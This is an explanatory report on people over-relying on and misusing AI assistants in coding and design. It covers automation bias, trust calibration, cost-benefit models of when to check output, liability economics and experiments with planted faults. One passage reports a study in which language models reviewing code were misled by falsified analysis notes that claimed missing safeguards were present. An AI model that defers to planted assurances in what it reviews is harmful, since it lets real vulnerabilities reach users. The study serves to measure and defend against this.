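# Over-reliance and misuse of AI assistants in coding and design work

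## What over-reliance and misuse mean

An AI assistant is a generative AI tool that produces code, text, images or interfaces for a person at work. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, or accepting any output with less checking than its risk warrants. Checking is any act that could reveal a fault, such as reading the output, testing it or comparing it with the requirements. Misuse means using an assistant for work it is unfit for, or in ways that an employer, project, contract or law forbids.

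Over-reliance and misuse can occur separately. A developer who ships a faulty function from a tool the company pays for has over-relied on the tool without breaking any rule. A designer who pastes a client's unreleased product photos into a chatbot, against the contract, has misused the tool even if every answer was flawless. Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from research on autopilots and control rooms that predates generative AI.

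### How the work runs today

Programmers use assistants in roughly three ways. Code completion suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores them. A chatbot responds to a plain-language request with code that the programmer copies into the project. A coding agent is given a goal, such as fixing a bug, then plans the change, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again as needed before it returns a result.

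The move from code completion to agents changes what the programmer sees. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) say that this move redistributes work as well as adding capability, because programmers now have to judge code they may not have written or followed as it took shape. They interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. One described scrolling through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. Another said they looked at little of what the agent did "unless it is not working". The sample is too small and has too many students to show how common this is.

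On GitHub, a site where teams store and share code, a user can assign an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature) to the company's agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can research the existing code, draft a plan and make its changes on a branch, a separate line of the code that leaves the main version unchanged. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it, and asks the user to review it when it finishes. The reviewer sees the changed lines, the results of automated tests, and any security alerts or missing approvals. By default, GitHub doesn't run certain automated workflows on the agent's work until a person approves them, because they can have access to secrets such as passwords, but the user can turn this requirement off. After the merge, the team releases the new version to its users.

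A reviewer can approve a change after a glance at the test results and miss a silent defect, one that passes the visible tests and shows only on closer inspection. Some programmers also work without tests or review. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of scientists who program, each about one task and how the scientist judged the AI's result. Running the code came up in 52.8% of accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. The respondents were researchers, most of them at US universities, so the figures probably understate how often professional software teams make these checks. The figures also count only the checks that respondents thought to mention.

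Design work follows a similar but looser process. A designer describes a screen, poster or logo in a prompt, and the tool returns pictures or an editable mock-up. The designer picks one, reworks it, shows it to the client and revises it until the client approves. Then developers build it or a printer prints it. Software can measure the contrast between text and background, but no test suite can determine whether a layout meets the brief or whether an illustration too closely resembles someone else's. The client's approval serves the same purpose as merging code, though the client may be the person least able to spot a technical fault. In both coding and design, AI-made work becomes accepted output once a person approves, merges, delivers or otherwise uses it.

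### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) provides the standard classification of what can go wrong with automation. Use is the ordinary case, in which an operator chooses to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated.

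In this report, "over-reliance" means what they call misuse, and "misuse" has its everyday sense of unsuitable or forbidden use. What they call disuse is close to under-reliance, which means rejecting or redoing correct AI output.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the problem is that the alarm should detect. Suppose a code scanner catches 90% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 10 of every 1,000 changes are flawed, the scanner raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. Since about 85% of its warnings are wrong, it is sensible for a developer to stop reading them, but that developer will eventually miss a warning that matters.

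In work with coding agents, an example of abuse is a manager who has agents write most changes and leaves developers to approve them with no time set aside for reading. This encourages over-reliance before any developer makes a mistake. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to treat over-reliance as a personal failing. The word describes an outcome, and a missed fault may come from fatigue, a misleading display or an impossible quota as easily as from too much faith in the tool.

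### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. They treat reliance as a behaviour and connect it to trust using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a developer an hour from a deadline may merge code they don't trust.

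Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches its reliability on the task. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

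The resolution and specificity of trust matter as well as its calibration. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a developer trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Trust has low specificity when it applies to the tool as a whole. A programmer with highly specific trust might accept an assistant's routine form-handling code but read every line of its encryption code, and be more careful for a while after the vendor changes the underlying model.

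Software engineering research has made little use of this work. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2026), in *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development*, argue that studies of AI assistants in the field have come to equate trust with the likelihood that a developer accepts generated code. They examined 2,670 full papers published by five leading conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024, and found that 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one referred to an established model of trust.

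Baltes and colleagues give two reasons not to measure trust by whether developers accept a tool's suggestions. Acceptance is behaviour, so it changes with time pressure, the task and the stakes even when trust doesn't. And even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether the tool deserved it. They also borrow a distinction from philosophy between trust that happens to match what the tool deserves and trust that rests on good evidence. A developer can reach the right level of trust by luck, or reach the wrong level by reasonably relying on performance reports that turn out to be forged. They say acceptance can still be a rough proxy when researchers compare, for example, two ways of presenting suggestions. Their sample ends in 2024, and newer papers may do better.

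They also describe "trust laundering", in which a developer who doubts the assistant may accept its code anyway, expecting the team's tests and reviewers to catch any problem. The developer is then trusting the pipeline instead of the assistant. If the reviewer also relies on the tests, nobody has checked what the tests don't cover.

### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it did not flag, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that result. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's directive without verifying it or despite other evidence against it, as when a developer accepts a suggested fix that contradicts the specification. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a reviewer overlooks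 a security hole because the AI review tool raised no alert.

Skitka's first experiment gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight task. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always right.

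Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Only one participant followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six.

The students followed the aid into error about two times in three, even though they underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 81 or 82%, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, when the true figure was 94%. On this evidence, lowering people's opinion of a tool will not by itself make them check it.

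Overall, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 out of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Whether that makes the aid worth using depends on which events the students missed, because a trivial gauge reading and an engine fire count equally in these totals. The experiment also differs from code review. Participants had ten seconds to react to a gauge while also operating a joystick, whereas code reviewers usually have more time.

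Newer work finds the same tendency when people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. For programming, *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) includes automation bias in "suggester preference", which means favouring suggestions from a more systematic or automated source without evidence that the source performs better.

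Handing the checking to a second AI does not remove the problem, because the second AI can defer as well. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that a missing safeguard was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it.

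### Two error rates, and why acceptance shows neither

When somebody knows which outputs were right, over-reliance and under-reliance become simple proportions:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

In a hypothetical set of 100 suggestions, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A user accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The user rejects 4 right suggestions, so the under-reliance rate is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Of the 88 suggestions the user accepts, 12 are wrong, or about 14%.

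A usage log would show only the 88% acceptance rate, which very different users could share. When 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong, a user who accepts 88 has accepted at least 8 of the wrong ones and possibly all 20.

| User | Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Faulty share of accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible at 88 acceptances | 80 | 8 | 88% | 40% | 0% | 9% |
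| The user above | 76 | 12 | 88% | 60% | 5% | 14% |
| Worst possible at 88 acceptances | 68 | 20 | 88% | 100% | 15% | 23% |

The user in the bottom row accepted every faulty suggestion and threw away 12 good ones. The reason the log can't tell these people apart is that acceptance mixes both error rates with the quality of the tool. If *r* is the share of outputs that are right, *U* the under-reliance rate and *O* the over-reliance rate, then

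acceptance rate = *r*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *r*)*O*

which in the example gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. That is one equation with two unknowns, or three if nobody has measured the tool.

The faulty share of accepted output affects customers, but it is a poor measure of how well people check. If the same user, with the same two error rates, had a tool that was right 95 times in 100, they would accept about 93 suggestions, only 3 of them faulty. The faulty share would drop from 14% to about 3%, even though the user would still accept 60% of the faulty suggestions.

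Initial acceptance is also misleading because developers change their minds. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers ultimately keep only 52% of AI suggestions. Developers presumably deleted some of the code because it was wrong and some because they no longer needed it, so the retention rate doesn't give the error rates either.

The two proportions treat each output as right or wrong and each response as yes or no, but real suggestions are often partly right and developers often edit them. The proportions also cover only the first half of the definition of over-reliance. A developer who merges an unread change to a payment system has checked less than the risk warrants, even if the change turns out to be correct, but the count records only that a correct output was accepted. How much checking a risk warrants depends on how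 much time and effort the checking takes.

Computing the rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can ensure this by planting the faults themselves. A company that studies its own records has to wait for people to find the faults, and until they do, it counts each output with an undiscovered bug as correctly accepted.

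## When it pays to check, and for whom

Checking takes time that could go to other work, so it isn't worth checking everything. A simple way to decide is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents on average. Five quantities are enough:

- *p*, the chance that an output contains a fault
- *L*, the loss the fault causes if it gets through
- *d*, the chance that a check finds the fault
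- *c*, the cost of the check
- *s*, the share of the loss that falls on the person who would do the checking

If the work contains a fault with probability *p*, the checker finds that fault with probability *d*, and missing it causes a loss *L*, then a check saves *p·d·L* on average. Checking is worthwhile for everyone together when this saving is greater than the cost of the check, *c*. The checker bears the full cost but only a share *s* of the loss, so checking is worthwhile for the checker when *s·p·d·L* is greater than *c*.

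Suppose 5% of the changes a coding agent makes to a billing system are faulty, and each fault costs $5,000 in refunds and repairs. A review costs $60 of a developer's time and finds 60% of faults, so it saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $150 on average, or $90 after the cost of the review. A developer who bears only 30% of the loss, perhaps in evenings spent on repairs, gains $45 from a $60 review and will skip it. A freelancer who has to cover the whole loss but believes that 1% of changes are faulty expects a review to save $30 and also skips it, which is the right choice if the estimate is correct.

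| Situation | True *p* | Believed *p* | Share of loss borne | Saving the checker expects | Saving for everyone | Net effect of skipping the $60 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned incentives | 5% | 5% | 30% | $45 | $150 | $90 worse off |
| Miscalibrated trust | 5% | 1% | 100% | $30 | $150 | $90 worse off |
| Sensible delegation | 1% | 1% | 100% | $30 | $30 | $30 better off |

All three people merge a change they haven't read, and the project's records look the same for each, but the remedies differ. The developer with the 30% share already knows how often the agent fails, so telling them will change nothing. A bigger stake in the result or paid time for review might help. The freelancer would already bear the whole loss and needs to know the true fault rate.

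With these costs, checking is worthwhile for everyone taken together once more than 2% of changes are faulty. For the developer, who bears 30% of the loss, it is worthwhile only above 6.7%. Between those rates, a developer with perfectly calibrated trust will still check too little. The example also shows a weakness in the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, because the rate is 100% even for someone who sensibly skips every check.

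### How long to look

A reviewer also decides how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn anything up. In its main example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, while missing one loses ten hours. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that rate, a tenfold drop in the share of faulty drafts shortens the check by 11.5 minutes, whether the drop is from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%.

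Improving the tool doesn't improve the finished work until the tool's fault rate falls below 0.85%. Workers who know the true rate check less after each improvement, so the same share of faults gets through. This exact result depends on the assumed search curve. With other curves, Lijo found that the share drifts as the tool improves.

Trusting a tool too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Workers who believe a tool is ten times more reliable than it is save about 12 minutes per task at first, but lose 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra faults. This holds when more than about 8.5% of drafts are faulty. Workers who underrate the tool by the same factor lose about 7 minutes.

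Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing. When the prompt understated the rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one model with its costs stated in the prompt, so it tests the arithmetic more than how people behave.

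### Do people weigh costs this way?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. Earlier research had often attributed it to cognitive bias. Across five experiments, 731 online workers in the United States had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time.

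Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest ones, where following a line is far less work than finding the route. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and people over-relied more with them than with highlights. In one version, the path turned blue after it ran through a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

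In the model's terms, the highlights lowered *c* and the bonus raised the checker's stake. But few faults in code are as obvious as a path through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the results may not carry over to high-stakes work or to generative tasks, which often have no single right answer.

Cost-benefit reasoning doesn't rule out automation bias either. Skitka's students underrated their aid, so too low an estimate of *p*, the chance that the aid is wrong, can't explain their errors. Perhaps checking the gauges took too much attention, or the students stopped looking because they had the aid.

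### Why success makes checking worse

Developers seldom know *p*, and a run of good results is weak evidence about it. If 5% of outputs are faulty, there is a 36% chance that 20 in a row will be sound. The chance that all 20 will *look* sound is higher, because checks miss some faults. A check that finds 60% of faults will find one in only 3% of outputs, so a developer has a 54% chance of reviewing 20 outputs without seeing a fault. Once that developer stops checking, they will count each faulty output as a success until its fault surfaces.

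For outputs of the same kind, a user could justify stopping after 149 checks in a row that find no faults, assuming the checks catch every fault. If they catch 60%, the number rises to 249. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, either result gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below the 2% threshold.

So far *d* has stayed fixed while *p* changed, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect the two to fall together. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated most of the work and left people to watch for failures. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators won't monitor a machine well after it has run acceptably for a long time. Making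 them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Suppose a new version of the coding agent cuts the fault rate from 5% to 3%, and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 60% to 30% because there is less to find. The share of all outputs with undetected faults then rises slightly, from 2% to 2.1%. Each check now saves only $45 on average, less than it costs, so the inattentive reviewer has a reason to stop checking altogether. A reviewer who remained attentive and still caught 60% of faults would save $90 per check.

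Bainbridge pointed out that abilities fade without use, and worried that operators who had once run plants by hand had skills that later generations would never acquire. A person usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony.

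The parallel with code review is loose. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display, not to reading code. The loss of skill applies more directly, because a programmer who rarely writes or debugs code gets little practice at spotting problems in it.

### Cheap to make, costly to check

When writing code took hours, authors could send reviewers only so much work. Now an author can produce a large change in minutes and pass it on. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft with two wrong figures. One fixes both and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other skims the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes, but whoever finds the mistakes will have to spend that time instead, and possibly much more.

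People are even less likely to check when the loss is split. If an author bears 10% of the $5,000 loss, a reviewer 20% and customers the rest, a check is worth $15 to the author and $30 to the reviewer. Neither will spend $60 on it, and the customers, who have the most to lose, can't inspect the code.

Reviewers can also reject AI output without checking it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares three responses to an AI answer: ignoring it, trusting it and verifying it. Verifying is best only in a middle range of reliability. If a check costs $60 and always shows whether the answer is correct, a correct answer is worth $200, and a wrong one does $5,000 of damage, then verifying is best when the answer has between a 30% and a 98.8% chance of being correct. Below 30%, ignoring the answer is better. A project flooded with poor contributions may therefore have good reason to under-rely on AI,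 even if it rejects some good contributions as a result.

The work of checking also limits which tools are worth having. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at regulated firms, argues that a tool can be worth using even if people review all its output, provided that checking takes much less work than producing, as with copying fields out of documents. The tool isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. Much design work probably falls between the two. A client can see at a glance whether a poster looks good, but has to search to find out whether it resembles somebody else's.

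### Who should bear the loss

If people check too little because they bear too small a share of the loss, one answer is to change who bears it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a principle for this, now called the least-cost-avoider or cheapest-cost-avoider principle. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) write in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that economic efficiency suggests putting the costs of accidents on the party or activity that "can most cheaply avoid them". The aim is to minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents, so spending $60 to prevent a $30 loss would make no sense.

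For AI-made code, the cheapest avoider depends on the fault. A vendor might block a common security mistake in every customer's code for pennies per change. But the developer may be the only one who knows that the client's invoices have to round down. When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of the fault on whoever can most easily pay or persuade the right party to act. That could be the company that employs the developer and buys the tool, since it already deals with the developer and the vendor.

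The principle works less well when either party could prevent the loss and neither knows whose precautions cost less. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that each has a reason to leave the work to the other, because one party's care lowers the expected liability of both. Code review has the same problem. After one review of the billing change, 2% of outputs still contain a fault, and a second, equally good review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60, exactly what it costs. Only the first review is well worth doing, so the author and the reviewer would each like the other to do it.

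Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines work better here, because a fine punishes the failure to take care whether or not an accident follows, though they assume an ideal regulator. A team can get a similar effect by requiring a named person to review each change before anyone merges it, at least if that person actually reads the change.

Both the vendor and the developer should usually take care with AI tools, because the vendor's tests and the developer's review catch different faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no consequences for it will invest too little in preventing it. It adds that the person who approves the last step currently faces consequences, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

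Sometimes the loss from an error can't be passed to anyone else. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) ask when a company can hand both a task and the responsibility for it to an outside AI service. They say this depends on how much it costs to establish that the output is correct and defensible, and on whether contracts, insurance or professional rules allow the company to transfer responsibility. If checking costs little and responsibility can be transferred, the company can buy the work like any other component. If either condition fails, they expect the company to keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off, even when an outside agent does the work. A lawyer, for example, remains responsible for a filed brief however well somebody has verified its citations.

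This is a theory that comes with examples from fields such as auditing and medicine but no test. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) reports that vendors' terms make users answerable for the output of coding assistants, so these assistants seem to be among the cases where responsibility does not shift.

A company that keeps the responsibility may still get too little checking, because the employee who clicks "approve" bears only part of the company's loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this gap in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their numerical illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Some workers then delegate more and check less than the employer would like, even though they judge their own interests correctly.

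### Where the model breaks down

The model treats *d* as a fixed number, but it depends heavily on who is checking. Huang and colleagues find that a tiny difference in checking skill can move a worker from doing the task by hand to delegating it, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them. An average detection rate from an experiment may therefore describe few programmers.

*L* is seldom known before something goes wrong, but a team can work backwards. With *p* at 5% and *d* at 60%, a $60 check pays if a fault would cost more than $2,000, and the team may be able to judge whether it would. An average can still mislead, because a $5,000 average might mean that 99 faults in 100 do no harm and one costs $500,000. A freelancer couldn't pay that, so the share of the loss they bear is smallest for the worst faults.

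The model also leaves out what people learn by checking. A review that finds nothing still gives some evidence about *p* and keeps the reviewer in practice, so counting only the faults caught undervalues the review.

Even so, the theory makes predictions that evidence could contradict:

- People who bear more of the loss will check more, even if their opinion of the tool stays the same.
- Telling people the true fault rate will change how much they check only if they had it wrong and have enough at stake.
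- Making output easier to check will reduce the faults that get through, while a more accurate tool will mainly save time until it is good enough to leave unchecked.
- As faults become rarer, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them, even with the same kinds of fault and the same time to look.
- Companies will hand over less of their review and sign-off when checking is expensive or when responsibility can't pass to the vendor.
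- If people with a large stake, accurate information and a cheap check still accept obvious faults, cost-benefit reasoning isn't enough and automation bias has to explain the rest.

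## Experiments on whether programmers catch faults in AI code

Experimenters who plant faults know which outputs are wrong, so they can count how often people accept them. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with a coding agent in a laboratory study of 36 programmers. The study followed up on their interviews, which had suggested that people accept plausible output without noticing how little they checked.

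### Silent defects and visible failures

Each participant did six short Python tasks. For each task, they asked the agent to write one function, which it put straight into the file. The researchers arranged for two of the six functions to be correct, two to have a silent defect, and two to fail visibly, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could hand in a function, it had to pass automated checks, which the researchers told them covered only basic functionality.

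Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They handed in the other 43 unfixed, an over-reliance rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 when they missed a defect and 4.30 when they fixed one, so asking them how sure they were would have been almost no help in judging the code.

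Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide to whether they had caught the defect, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed it and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect, against 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove that longer checking finds more faults, because participants who found a fault then had to spend time repairing it.

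More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The sample was also young and mostly of intermediate skill.

### One defect, and where checking broke down

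One task asked for a function that adds up what each member owes from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version treated a refund like a cancellation. It ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. Whether a test exposes this depends entirely on what goes into it, as these made-up amounts show:

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Exposes the defect? |
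|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The second test is sensible because cancellations are part of the task, but it can't reveal this fault. The third takes no longer to run, but it is harder to think of.

This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and participants fixed it 9 times out of 12. The hardest was in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty version also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. Only 1 participant in 12 fixed it, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

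Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got. The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without a targeted test.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
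| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Very few participants skipped checking altogether, but in 29 of the 43 failures they relied on the required checks or did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five more, they tested a plausible risk that wasn't the real one. In another five, they misread evidence that was on the screen, and in the last four they saw the defect but didn't manage to repair it.

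This complicates the cost-benefit account of checking, because nearly everyone did some checking and much of it had almost no chance of finding a fault. A usage log showing that a developer ran the code twice would not distinguish useful tests from useless ones. Typing was also a poor guide to useful checking. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of the task not typing (62%, against 43% for the others), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

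Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round they chose better tests and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Their confidence barely changed. Because everyone got the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

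### How long a failure keeps people alert

A visible failure might also make people more careful on the next task. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When the AI got a task right in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%), perhaps because one success was enough to restore their trust.

The evidence for this is thin. Each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so the two figures come from different people, and the 9% comes from only six of them. A few weak programmers in that group could have produced much of the gap. Across all tasks, participants caught about 40% of silent defects, whether they came before or after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, which seems right. The pattern does fit the older finding that people stop watching a machine that has been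 working well.

### Right answers are easier to recognise than wrong ones

Some researchers have proposed that programmers review assertions instead of whole programs, since faults might be easier to spot in something shorter. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program when a stated condition doesn't hold, and it can express what a function is supposed to achieve. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

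In an online survey, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They had to say whether the assertion correctly described the function. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions, an under-reliance rate of 26%, but only 49% of the wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 51%. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

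The worst case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The wrong assertion gave [1, 1] as the expected result, so a correct function would have failed the test. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may tend to accept whatever an AI proposes, or it may be harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment can't distinguish between them because every assertion came from an AI, with no human-written ones for comparison. The times fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Participants took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

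Participants took longer with an accurate plain-language comment beside the assertion than with no comment, and judged no better. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required lowered accuracy compared with accurate comments, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no comment. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer much easier to verify. A comment that readers have to compare with the code clause by clause adds to what they must check.

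In the survey, neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, unlike in the agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, because participants in the agent study did better if they could devise a test that exposed the fault and repair the code, while survey respondents judged one line. A developer at work could also run a doubtful assertion on a few examples, which should expose many of the wrong ones.

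### Secure code with and without an assistant

Security flaws are often clear examples of silent defects, because a program can do what its user wants and pass every test while still letting an attacker in. Researchers have mostly studied these flaws by having one group write code with an AI assistant and another group write it without one.

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each wrote two pieces of Java, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one used OAuth, a system that lets an application read someone's Gmail with their permission but without their password. The researchers told the developers in advance that their code would be assessed for security.

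Everyone completed the easier task, but Copilot helped with the harder one, where 20 of 22 developers with it produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the programs in either group was fully secure. On the easier task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it used an outdated encryption protocol or left the version unspecified. Nobody in either group made the program check that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was contacting. On the harder task, every program the researchers assessed lacked a standard protection against forged requests.

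Few developers noticed security faults in their programs. Across 88 self-assessments, they disagreed only 11 times with the statement that they had solved the task securely, 3 times with Copilot and 8 times without. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of the 8 may have disagreed simply because their program didn't work. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security to Copilot, while five others pasted in a sentence from the task description that mentioned it.

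These results don't show that Copilot is harmless. When every program in both groups has a security flaw, counting fully secure programs can't show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure. Copilot also increased the number of insecure programs that could be shipped. If a team released every program that ran, 22 attempts at the harder task would have produced 20 insecure programs with Copilot and 10 without it, even though all the working programs were flawed in both cases.

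### Why the earlier security studies disagree

Three earlier experiments each reached a different conclusion. All used tools that are now several generations old, so their results are more useful as history than as a guide to current risk.

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Tasks | Security result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | OpenAI's code-cushman-001 | One project in C, done at home over two weeks | Critical bugs at most 10% more frequent with AI |
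| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, 85% of them students | OpenAI's Codex | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Fewer secure answers with AI on four of the five |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | GitHub Copilot | Two problems in C | Better with AI on the harder problem, no major difference on the easier one |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o | Two tasks in Java | No fully secure program with or without AI |

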